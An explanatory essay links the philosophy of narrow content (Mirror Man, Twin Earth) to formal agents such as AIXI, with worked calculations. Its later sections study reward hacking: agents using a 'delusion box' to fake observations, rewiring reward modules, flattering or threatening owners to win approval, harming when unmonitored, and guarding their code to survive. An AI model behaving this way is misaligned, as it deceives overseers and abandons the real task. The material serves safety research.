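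The next example is Mirror Man, whose left and right halves match perfectly. He has two matching thoughts of the form "Kit is human". One is about the philosopher Kit Fine, who is standing on one side of him, and is true. The other is about a waxwork of Fine on his other side, and is false. Both thoughts belong to the same agent at the same time in the same world.

A machine version sounds less strange. Imagine a symmetrical robot between two tanks, with a camera and a control program on each side. The programs are in identical states, and each has the goal "keep that tank full of water". One tank is full. The other is empty, but someone has painted its front so that it looks full. If the goals have the same content *C*, and the world *w*, the robot *r* and the time *t* are the only other things that matter, then both of these must hold:

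*C*(*w*, *r*, *t*) = satisfied, because of the full tank;

*C*(*w*, *r*, *t*) = not satisfied, because of the painted tank.

That is a contradiction, so no such *C* exists.

One can avoid the contradiction by including the thought itself in the circumstances, along with the world, agent and time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call this view thought relativism. They accept that it escapes their counterexamples but worry that it makes narrow content too easy to find, because we could then give every thought the same content and let the circumstances account for all differences in truth.

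This worry is manageable for an engineer, who can specify which of the two goals is meant by recording which program and camera it belongs to, as engineers do anyway. Assigning the same content to every goal would be useless because nobody could predict anything from it, whereas "Keep the tank in front of this camera full" lets us predict what the program will do when the picture changes. Requiring content to explain behaviour would therefore exclude the trivial assignments. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, complains that the book largely neglects this role of content, although that role led many philosophers to internalism.

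### Replies to Mirror Man

Several critics doubt that Mirror Man is possible as described. Perhaps being on the left is itself a qualitative property, in which case his two thoughts differ. Jerzak mentions a molecule that comes in two mirror-image forms, one in oranges and the other in lemons. Even if the fruits differed in nothing else, a cook who asked for a lemon and got an orange would have reason to complain. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne can use other kinds of symmetry, such as a spherical agent that looks the same when rotated. They add that the agent may not need to be perfectly symmetrical, as long as its asymmetries have nothing to do with its psychology. For example, two copies of a program on one machine occupy different parts of its memory, but this doesn't affect their goals if neither copy uses information about its location.

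Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that Mirror Man's two hemispheres are in effect two agents. If so, we can distinguish the thoughts by specifying which agent has each one. The suggestion seems right for the robot if its programs never exchange data, since the robot is then much like two robots on one chassis. It is less convincing if the programs share a battery and a planner that decides which tank to fill first. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the original case and argues that the case does not refute internalism on any of them.

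Others object to assigning contents to individual thoughts at all. Jerzak cites Stalnaker's doubt that we can pick out a belief without mentioning its content and then ask what its content would have been on Twin Earth. If content instead belongs to the whole agent, the robot wants two full tanks and has one, which is not a contradiction. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also prefers to treat content as a matter of the whole agent's state, but he thinks this makes things worse for internalists, because without individual thoughts they can't retreat to thought relativism. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne defend their focus on thoughts in *Reply to Byrne*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also concede that some of their criticisms of whole-agent content are not decisive, and describe a version of it that Mirror Man would not threaten.

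The answer to this dispute may differ between AI systems. A language agent can store each goal as a separate sentence in a file, so an engineer can ask what each sentence is about. A reward-trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to a single goal, so content may belong only to the system as a whole.

In his review of *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that the argument works against the usual definition of narrow content but thinks it reveals little about the environment. He enlarges the example to a symmetrical galaxy in an asymmetrical universe. A thinker in this galaxy has two matching thoughts, *Kit1 is being observed* and *Kit2 is being observed*. Only one Kit is being observed, by someone outside the galaxy, so only one of the thoughts is true. By the same reasoning, we could conclude that content does not depend only on the galaxy's qualitative properties, but nobody would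 infer that thinking about Kit1 depends on something in another galaxy. Chalmers concludes that content depends on particular things as well as on qualities, and that these particular things may all be internal.

He therefore lets a thinker's own experiences or symbols contribute to content. One of Mirror Man's thoughts could be about whatever causes *this* experience and the other about whatever causes *that* one. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, defend a similar view. Likewise, one of the robot's goals could be about the tank that causes this program's signals and the other about the tank that causes that program's. But duplicates do not share such contents, because each copy's goal is about the source of its own signals, just as each copy of a robot with the goal "keep my battery charged" looks after its own battery. This reply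 therefore keeps the idea that content can be internal but gives up the idea that all identical copies share it. The copies do share a pattern, which each completes with its own signals.

In the chapter *Quasi-internalism* (2018), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne suspect that this kind of view is too weak to be interesting, because anyone can invent a content assignment that satisfies it. Bourget and Mendelovici reply that an invented assignment doesn't count unless thinkers actually represent the contents it assigns. That is a fair defence of internalism as a thesis, but it is less help to an engineer, who still has to find out what the machine represents.

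In *The nature of content*, Sawyer (2020) objects that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to distinguish indexical from non-indexical thought. The robot's two goals do seem to differ only because each contains the words "that tank", but it is easy to construct an example without them. Suppose one program learned its goal from H2O and the other from XYZ, and each has the goal that every tank in the building be full of the liquid it learned from. If every tank is full of H2O, only one goal is satisfied. *Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* (2022) argues that internalists will deny that the paired thoughts differ in truth value. In the two-tank example, they would have to deny that one program has succeeded and the other failed, which is hard to believe when one tank is full and the other is empty.

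*Reply to Pietroski* (2021) argues that internalists can't avoid Mirror Man just by giving up the idea that content determines what a thought applies to. If that is right, conceptual roles and functions from environments don't escape the argument merely because neither is supposed to determine truth without help. One remaining difficulty is that content is also supposed to explain reasoning. If one of the robot's programs learns "that tank is leaking", this is a reason for it to start pumping, but not a reason for the other program to do so. The two goals have the same narrow content, so that content can't explain why the news is relevant to only one of them. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think a relation between thoughts explains this better than a shared content does. A familiar example of such a relation in software is two lines of a program using the same variable. The variable links the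 report of the leak to the right goal without anyone having to say what the variable is about.

### Which theories could an engineer use?

An engineer would need some knowledge of a real machine's internal workings, and usually other information, to apply any of the five theories to it.

| Theory | What to find out about the inside | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The features by which the machine identifies its target | A range of environments in which the words of the description stay fixed |
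| Conceptual role | The causes and effects of the goal state | A way to separate the goal from beliefs |
| Function from environments | How the state would acquire its object in each environment | A theory of wide content |
| Diagonal proposition | Which internal state to hold fixed, and in which program | A theory of wide content and a range of environments |
| Sets of scenarios | What the machine would conclude if it accepted a full description of its surroundings | A vocabulary free of words like "water" |

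Conceptual role is the easiest of these to study in a reward-trained robot. An engineer can alter the camera image or the gauge reading and record what happens to the internal state and the pump. These tests would show how the robot will behave in many situations, including some that never arose in training. But they would not establish what counts as success, so the engineer would need another theory to decide whether the robot had achieved its goal or only stopped pumping.

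Daniel Dennett proposed another method in 1982 that doesn't require the subject to answer questions. It describes a subject's view of the world by finding the environments to which the subject is ideally suited, where its attempts to satisfy its desires always succeed. The method could work for cats and dogs, and so perhaps for robots. A well-known weakness is that a body can be suited to a fact without the mind representing it. A baby pulls its hand away from something hot, but this doesn't show that it believes extreme heat is damaging. A worse problem here is that the engineer can't say which environments suit the robot without already knowing whether it wants a full tank or a high reading.

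The theory of scenarios is more practical for a language agent, because an engineer can question the agent directly. The engineer could ask, "If it turns out that the liquid in every lake you know has always been XYZ, is a tank of it full of water?" An agent with Oscar's concept should answer yes. If the engineer then asks about XYZ in the lakes of a distant planet the agent has never visited, it should answer no. Together, the answers distinguish a concept tied to local samples from one that covers any watery liquid. However, the agent might be repeating what it has read about Twin Earth. The engineer would also need evidence that the internal states behind the answers are the ones that control the pump.

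The diagonal proposition gives the best account of a goal that the Earth robot and the twin laboratory's robot could share. It gives a condition for success, rules out a tank that only looks full of water, and does not require the robot to know any chemistry. To use it, an engineer would have to locate the state that guides the pumping, record which program and which tank it belongs to, and look up what that state came from. This is fairly straightforward if the robot learned to track a liquid. But the reward-trained robot's state came from both full tanks and high gauge readings, so the diagonal can't show which of them is the robot's goal.

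## Do formal agents value their observations or the world?

It is hard to tell what a trained robot's goal is about, partly because nobody wrote the goal down. Theorists who study idealised agents avoid this difficulty by writing a utility function themselves and working out how an agent would maximise it, but they still have to decide what the function ranks. A *world-directed utility* ranks states of the environment, including states the agent never observes. An *observation-based utility* ranks *interaction histories*, sequences of the agent's actions and observations. Many of the best-known formal agents have an observation-based utility, so a full tank affects their utility only through its effect on their histories.

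### Histories, beliefs and choices

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) clearly states the standard model. At each time step *t*, the agent sends an action *a*ₜ to its environment and receives an observation *o*ₜ. Its history after *t* steps is *h* = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). For the water-collecting robot, the actions might be "pump" and "wait", and an observation might consist of a camera image and a gauge reading.

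The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The model represents each possible environment as a computer program *q* that takes actions as input and outputs observations, and *ρ*(*q*) is the agent's initial degree of belief in that program. As the history grows, the agent rules out every program that would have produced different observations. It uses the remaining programs to calculate *ρ*(*o* | *ha*), the probability that it will observe *o* if it takes action *a* after history *h*.

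The utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and a weight *w* usually makes later utility count for less. Two equations then define the value of a history and of an action:

*v*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + maxₐ *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = Σₒ *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) *v*(*hao*)

The first adds the utility of the present history to the value of the best next action. The second averages over what the agent might observe after an action. The agent always takes the action with the highest value.

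Suppose the robot has one step left, and *u* is 1 if the last gauge reading is "full" and 0 otherwise. If the robot believes with probability 0.8 that pumping will produce that reading, pumping has an expected utility of 0.8 and waiting has 0, so the robot pumps. Some of the programs it assigns probability to may describe a tank in great detail, but *u* depends only on the reading.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the most famous agent of this type, AIXI, in 2000. Each of its observations includes a reward, and the utility of a history is the latest reward. AIXI's initial beliefs favour simple environments. A program of |*q*| bits gets a weight of 2^−|*q*|, so a 110-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 100-bit one.

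*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI treats every computable environment and reward function as a hypothesis. It maximises expected total reward averaged over all of them, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, but it shows how an agent would behave if it could always find the best strategy for its utility function.

The 2012 post *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen that the agent wants to be as high as possible. It also says that AIXI cannot connect the bars to any pattern in the environment, which is too strong. If a full tank reliably raised the bars, AIXI would quickly learn this and keep the tank full, but only to raise the bars. It would stop if it found an easier way to raise them.

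### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave such agents an easier way to change their observations. Their "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent and can rewrite what the agent observes. Each action combines an ordinary command, such as "pump", with a program *d* for the box. If the environment sends out *o*ₑ, the agent receives *d*(*o*ₑ). At first the box passes everything on unchanged. A screen in front of the robot's camera would be a crude version of the box.

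A reward-seeking agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *P* be the agent's probability that the box works, and let *r* be the average reward it would expect in a world with a working box if it left the box alone. Rewards are never negative, so using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth *r* if the box works and at most 1 if it doesn't, so at most *rP* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box once

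*P* > *rP* + (1 − *P*), which is the same as *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91.

The agent may well use the box at a lower value of *P*, because this calculation compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If honest work earns 0.6 whether or not the box works, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, the agent will use it once *P* exceeds 0.6. And since every action has two parts, the agent may be able to program the box and go on pumping at the same time. A failed attempt would then lose no reward, so any chance of success would be enough.

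The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough to find out about the box. An agent that never tried anything like it might keep *P* low and go on filling the tank, but only because it didn't know about the box.

Hibbard calls the delusion box, in a sense, a formal version of *wireheading*, which means raising a measured reward by interfering with the measurement instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat so that they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. The reward-seeking agent is better off than the rats in one respect, because it has to fake only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it still sees its surroundings.

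### Seeking goals, predictions or knowledge

Replacing the reward signal with a goal doesn't remove the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward, but its utility is 1 at the moment its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of getting there. If *m* faked observations would be enough to show success, and the honest route takes *n* steps, the agent will use the box once *P*, the probability it assigns to the box working, exceeds 2^(*m* − *n*). If two faked observations are enough and filling the tank takes ten steps, the threshold is 1/256, so the agent will use a box that it thinks has a 0.4 per cent chance of working. It also has to replace its observations, not just a reward, so it can no longer see the world.

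A prediction-seeking agent earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation. The real environment is complicated and causes mistakes, so Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will program the box to send a predictable sequence.

A knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories that it had thought improbable, because these rule out the most candidate environments. The box does not help it, because an output that the agent programmed itself cannot teach it anything about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue that the best possible agent of this type will not consistently use the box, and they suggest that it may be the most suitable design for a general AI. However, it would be a poor choice for looking after a tank, because it would want to know what the tank contained but would not care whether that was water, and it might drain the tank to see what happened. Hibbard argues more generally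 that its utility function is too specialised for most human purposes.

Hibbard also remarks that these arguments "are not complete proofs", and Ring and Orseau mostly call their results "statements" supported by "arguments". The argument about the reward-seeking agent is the most secure, because it needs little more than the inequality and the exploration assumption. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is looser, since an agent that does not use the box *consistently* might still use it sometimes.

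An agent can also combine a goal with a desire for knowledge. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. If someone's distribution strongly favours feeling warm, a chill counts as a surprise, and dressing warmly reduces it. The agent prefers plans with a low score, which is the expected surprise relative to the goal minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. A delusion box that always showed a full tank would bring the surprise close to 0 and the information to 0, so its score would be about 0. If honest pumping had a surprise of 2 and gained 3 units of information, it would score −1, and the agent would prefer it to the box. If pumping gained only 1 unit, it would score 1, and the agent would prefer the box. The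 desire for knowledge can therefore keep such an agent pumping honestly, but only while there is enough left to learn about the tank.

Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code, because the box will supply full reward as long as the agent survives. A robot like this would guard its computer. It would keep the tank full only if an empty tank might lead its owners to switch it off.

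All these agents maximise their utility by definition, but Levine notes that an agent trained with rewards often doesn't adopt reward as its goal. The delusion box therefore shows what follows from a certain kind of utility function, not what every trained system will do.

### Moving the utility function inside the agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that an agent should compute utility itself from its history instead of receiving a reward from outside. Suppose the robot has a module that outputs 1 when the gauge and the camera both show a full tank. A reward-seeking robot treats the module as part of the environment and tries to predict its output. It predicts an output of 1 if it rewires the module to always output 1, so it rates rewiring highly.

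Dewey's robot uses the module's present function to evaluate each possible future. In the future where it rewires the module and does nothing else, the gauge and camera still show an empty tank, so the present function gives that future a value of 0 and the robot gains nothing by rewiring.

The two robots differ in a way similar to Putnam's two theories of "water". The reward-seeking robot judges each possible future by the standard the module sets in that future, just as the theory Putnam rejected lets the local liquid in each world set the standard for water there. Dewey's robot applies its present standard to every future, much as Putnam applied the standard of actual samples to every world. But unlike Putnam's standard, which concerns what the liquid is, the robot's standard still concerns what the robot observes.

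Designers may not know the right function in advance, so Dewey also allowed the agent to be uncertain about it. The agent then gives each history the average

Σ_U *P*(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*),

where *P*(*U* | *h*) is the probability, given the history, that *U* is the right utility function. If the robot thinks it 70 per cent likely that its owners want a full tank and 30 per cent likely that they want an empty one, filling the tank scores 0.7 and emptying it 0.3. These figures can change when the owners say what they want.

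In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI researcher Abram Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem, which Dewey's design solves, is that an agent that tries to maximise its predicted reward has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. The hard problem arises when the function has to measure something like how much people approve of a plan, because an agent can usually manipulate the measure. For example, if the function gives 1 to histories in which the owners say they are satisfied, the robot could flatter or threaten them until they say so, and its present function would still give that history a 1.

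One response to the hard problem is to have the agent choose the action that people would most approve of, without planning to win their approval later. Demski points out that designers must then trust the agent's learned model of people's judgements, and that not planning ahead may make the agent less capable.

The delusion box fits neither problem neatly, and Dewey's design does not remove it. Demski describes a system that has learned from examples to recognise bridge-building. Whether the system seeks reward or computes its own utility, it has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its trainers could add examples of this trick, marked as failures, but they could not anticipate every other trick.

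In principle, a utility function over whole histories can do better than one over observations alone, because a history also records actions. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is vulnerable partly because its utility depends only on observations. A function over histories could give 0 to any history in which the robot fetched a screen, or give 1 only to histories in which the robot followed an approved plan. But an engineer who could write out the whole plan would have little need for an agent to find one. The function also could not penalise a screen that somebody else put up if the robot's history contained no sign of it.

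### Utility functions for every history

Before 2025, several writers had suggested giving AIXI a different utility function. In a 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen complained that the original could optimise only its input and not unobserved aspects of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) worked out a rigorous general version in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, partly because they worried that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward those creators chose.

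Their agent needs no reward signal, because its designers can choose almost any utility function over finite and infinite histories, provided it is continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition, there may be no best thing to do. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, and zero if it never presses it. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives it more utility, but waiting forever gives it none. The goal "from some point on, the tank is always full" also breaks the condition, because no finite stretch of history can show whether the agent has achieved it.

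Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow far more utility functions than the original AIXI did, but all of them are functions of the interaction history. A designer could require a full gauge reading, a clear image and a chemical test at every step. If the robot could forge all three without changing any other input to the utility function, the forgery would have the same utility as a full tank.

They also have to deal with histories that end. Some of the programs in AIXI's beliefs stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, if the robot gives "full" a probability of 0.5 and "not full" 0.3, 0.2 is unaccounted for.

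On one interpretation, the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies, and the designer must assign a utility to the history that ends there. On the other, the agent does not know what comes next, so the 0.2 could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter consider a cautious agent that assigns it to the worst one. If "full" has a utility of 10 and "not full" has 2, the cautious value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. On the death interpretation, with a utility of 0 for a history that ends, the value is 5.6.

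The choice between these interpretations can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2^−*t*. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. On the death interpretation, always taking the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent takes the safe action.

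Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is worth more on the ignorance interpretation. Every continuation in this example gives a reward of at least 1 per step, so the agent counts on a total of 1 even in the worst case. It adds 1 for each step at which it expects the risk to succeed, which comes to 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The sum is 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

The death interpretation seems the safer choice for a robot whose next action might smash its computer. But a program in the agent's beliefs may also stop because it is a poor hypothesis, which is not evidence of danger. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth writes that he does not think the death interpretation has been sufficiently justified. He and Hutter admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst either. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the death and worst-case interpretations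 agree, because the worst continuation gives the same reward as death.

### Environments that no history can tell apart

However general the utility function, it cannot distinguish two environments that always look the same to the agent. Suppose environments *q*₁ and *q*₂ give every observation the same probability after every possible history and action. Let *π* be any policy, that is, any rule for choosing actions. The probability of a history *h* in environment *q* is a product of the probabilities of its steps:

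*P*(*h* | *q*, *π*) = ∏ₜ *π*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁) *q*(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁*a*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history before step *t*. Every factor is the same for *q*₁ and *q*₂, so each history is equally likely in both. Expected utility is the sum of *P*(*h* | *q*, *π*) *u*(*h*) over histories, so it must be the same too, whatever *u* is. No function of the history can prefer one of these environments to the other.

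If *q*₁ is Earth and *q*₂ is Twin Earth, and nothing the robot can do would reveal the difference between H2O and XYZ, then no observation-based utility can express the kind reading of "keep the tank full of water". It would have to assign the same history 1 on Earth and 0 on Twin Earth. An observation-based utility is therefore narrow. Two internal duplicates with the same recorded history and the same function assign the same utility, wherever they are. Unlike a conceptual role, an observation-based utility also determines exactly what counts as success, but success means having the right history.

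The restriction depends on what the robot can do. A robot that can send samples to a chemist will have different histories on the two planets, and its designers can assign high utility only to histories in which the tests indicate H2O. So an observation-based utility function can require much more than clear liquid on camera. But it can't rank H2O above a substitute that would pass every test available to the robot.

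One might try to escape the restriction by giving the agent a hidden reward that depends on the real contents of the tank. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity whose results she may never see. The agent can estimate a hidden reward from its history and maximise the estimate without changing its expected utility. Because the estimate depends only on the history, some observation-based utilities amount to the agent's best guess about the world.

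But a guess that no evidence can affect depends entirely on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose one of two lakes holds H2O and the other XYZ, and nothing the robot can do will reveal which is which. The robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the left lake holds the H2O, and its hidden reward is 1 for H2O and 0 for XYZ.

| The robot's choice | Estimated reward | If the H2O is on the left | If the H2O is on the right |
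|---|---|---|---|
| Left lake | 0.9 | gets H2O | gets XYZ |
| Right lake | 0.1 | gets XYZ | gets H2O |

The robot goes left in both environments. If it is wrong, it will never observe evidence of its error and will keep estimating its reward at 0.9.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* concludes that rewards should depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. It compares a reward without observable consequences to caring about a "Flying Spaghetti Monster" whose existence makes no difference to anything. That is reasonable if nobody could detect the difference, but a difference the robot can't detect may be obvious to someone else. For example, the robot's liquid might flow to a boiler in another town and ruin it. If no news of the boiler reached the robot, its histories would be the same as if it had supplied H2O.

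The same difficulty arises for events after the agent's history has ended. The post imagines a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. The client may live or die after the robot's last observation, but the finished history is the same either way. A utility function over histories could therefore reward the robot for stepping forward, or for a high estimated chance that the client would survive, but not for the client's actual survival.

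However, a function of the history can sometimes express a preference for an original, such as the child's for one of the two blankets. If the robot watched the machine make the copy and kept track of the original, its history depends on which blanket ends up on the bed, so its utility can be higher for the original. But if someone swaps the blankets while the robot is switched off and leaves no trace, the robot will assign the same utility whichever blanket is on the bed.

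## Does a utility function over a world model reach the world?

An agent that scores its own observations has a reason to put a screen showing a full tank in front of its camera. A designer could remove that reason by having the utility function score what the agent believes about the tank instead. These beliefs are part of the agent's world model, its learned representation of the hidden states that produce its observations. The model can include a state in which the camera shows a full tank while the tank is empty, and the utility function can give that state a 0.

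Hibbard called utility functions over a world model "model-based utility functions", and used his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and since he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cared whether they were happy, and judged this from his mental model. A film that evening would show him things that weren't happening, but it would change only his model of a make-believe world.

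### From a history to a utility

An agent with a model-based utility function first looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations:

λ(*h*) = argmax_q *P*(*h* | *q*) *ρ*(*q*)

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the observations in *h* given the actions in *h*, and *ρ*(*q*) is the agent's initial belief in *q*, which is higher for shorter programs, as in AIXI. The selected program, *q*₀, is the agent's world model. It can include chance events, so a single program can describe an unpredictable environment.

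As *q*₀ runs, it passes through internal states such as "tank full" and "tank empty". Let *z* be one possible history of these states. The agent can't observe *z*, so it averages over the possibilities:

*u*(*h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) *u*_q₀(*h*, *z*)

If a full tank is worth 1 and an empty one 0, this sum is just the probability that the tank is full. Suppose that probability is 0.3, and the robot considers putting up a screen that always shows a full tank. The model predicts the same picture whether the tank is full or empty, so by Bayes's theorem the probability of a full tank after seeing the picture is

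(1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.3.

The robot gains nothing from the screen. This works only because the history records that the robot put the screen up.

One of Hibbard's two worked examples tests the idea against a simple delusion box. The environment contains a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess at the previous step matches the variable's current value. It can normally see the variable, but it can also overwrite its observation with any value. During a training period, it learns that the observation and the variable differ. After it overwrites the observation for a step or two, the old value usually comes back, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

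An agent that keeps looking at the variable can predict it on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it keeps looking. An agent whose utility depended on matching its *observation* would leave the box on, because it could then match every time.

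The example doesn't show that the agent will never use the box. Once it has seen the new value, it could overwrite its observations until the next random change and lose nothing. Hibbard notes that an agent in a fully predictable environment would eventually have no reason to keep observing. It would also have no reason to delude itself, since false observations don't raise its utility. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

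### Finding "water" in a learned model

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In chess this is easy, because the designer can program the model too. If nobody knows anything about the environment, it is impossible. The physical world lies in between. For such cases, Hibbard requires the designer to supply *specifications*, which an algorithm matches to structures in the model once the agent has learned it. A specification can consist of text, pictures, recordings or tables of numbers. For example, a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy needs one specification to find John Smith in the model and another to find his health.

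In Hibbard's other worked example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent observes two true-or-false variables, which usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent's model needs a third, unobserved variable, which the specification matches. If the model had no unobserved variable, or several, the match would fail. The agent would then either fail too or keep learning to try to find a match.

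The tank shows how a match could fail in practice. Suppose the specification is "H2O", and nothing the robot can do would distinguish H2O from XYZ. A program that represents two liquids will usually be longer than one that represents a single liquid, so the agent's preference for simple models gives it less weight at the start. Both programs give every history the same probability, so no evidence will change their relative weights. The most probable model therefore has only one liquid and lacks the distinction the designer wanted the agent to care about. "H2O" will match that one liquid or nothing.

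A designer could program in the distinction between the liquids from the start, but the robot would still need a way to tell which one it had. A better solution is to give the robot a chemical test. The difference between the liquids then affects what the robot observes, so a model that leaves it out will make worse predictions.

### When is a test worth paying for?

Suppose the robot's model does distinguish the liquids. Its tank is full, and it believes with probability 0.8 that the liquid is H2O and with probability 0.2 that it is XYZ. Running a chemical assay, which is always accurate, lowers the robot's utility by 0.05. Draining the tank and refilling it from a certified supply of H2O lowers it by 0.1.

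On the kind reading, the robot expects 0.80 if it leaves the tank alone. If it pays for the assay and replaces the liquid only when it turns out to be XYZ, it expects

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) − 0.05 = 0.93.

| Plan | Kind reading | Appearance reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tank alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Replace the liquid without testing it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Test the liquid and replace it if it is XYZ | 0.93 | 0.93 |

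On the kind reading, the robot therefore tests the liquid. On the appearance reading, a tank of either liquid has a utility of 1 before any deductions, so the robot would lose utility by testing for a difference that doesn't matter to it. The role reading gives the same result if XYZ is certain to fill water's role. If XYZ might poison someone, the robot could have a reason to test on the role reading too.

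A robot that prefers H2O won't always test the liquid. With these costs, it would leave the tank alone if it were 95 per cent sure of H2O, and it would replace the liquid without testing if it thought XYZ was more likely. An engineer who saw the robot decline a test would need to know how confident it was before concluding that it was indifferent to H2O.

If the designer simply rewarded a positive test result, a robot could earn the reward by pouring bottled H2O into the assay machine and ignoring the tank. The robot in the table would waste money by doing this, because the result would be the same whatever the tank held.

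*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) presents a general framework for agents that cannot always see their reward. The environment produces a reward at every step, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it, and the agent may have to act or accept a penalty to see it. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is as bad as if the owner had been there. An agent that took the missing reward to mean that all actions were equally good could learn to do harm whenever nobody was watching.

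Looking can also spoil the thing the agent cares about. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an agent that uses levers on the outside of a closed box to make paperclips inside it. The agent can open a shutter to see in, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. It should therefore look only now and then, to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. An agent that valued the *sight* of paperclips would have little reason to keep it closed.

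### A state-based utility that rewards delusion

It may seem that any utility function over states of the world will make an agent avoid delusion. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample. They divide the state of the world into an inner state *x* and a function *d*, which represents what the agent has done to its reward sensor. An honest sensor passes on whatever number it receives, while a sensor fixed at 1 always outputs 1. Now define

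*u*(*x*, *d*) = *d*(*u*′(*x*)),

where *u*′ gives 1 for a full tank and 0 for an empty one.

| | Honest sensor | Sensor fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full tank | 1 | 1 |
| Empty tank | 0 | 1 |

This function ranks states of the world, and an agent could compute its expected value from a perfect model. But it gives the highest possible utility to an empty tank with a broken sensor. The agent can know that the tank is empty and still be fully satisfied, because it values the sensor's output. Since the sensor is part of the world, even a goal about sensor readings can be written as a utility function over states of the world.

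A utility function that ignores *d* protects an agent from this, because expected utility then depends only on the probabilities of the inner states, and the agent gains nothing by breaking the sensor. Everitt and Hutter also show that the incentive to break the sensor remains small if the sensor's condition can change a state's utility only slightly. They report that Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument applies to both.

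Learning the utility function from rewards makes the problem worse. The function in the table always matches the reward the agent receives, whether or not the sensor is accurate, so no reward can be evidence against it. Only a low initial probability keeps it from influencing the agent.

An agent can also delude itself about which utility function is correct. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that it is worth 1. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude that losing is good, since only the second hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for a loss. It therefore expects a utility of 1 from this plan. Everitt and Hutter propose allowing only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match those predicted by its current beliefs about utility. Losing is then worth (2/3)(−1)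 + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, which is less than the 0 the program assigns to a neutral result, so it tries not to lose.

### Paths to a reward

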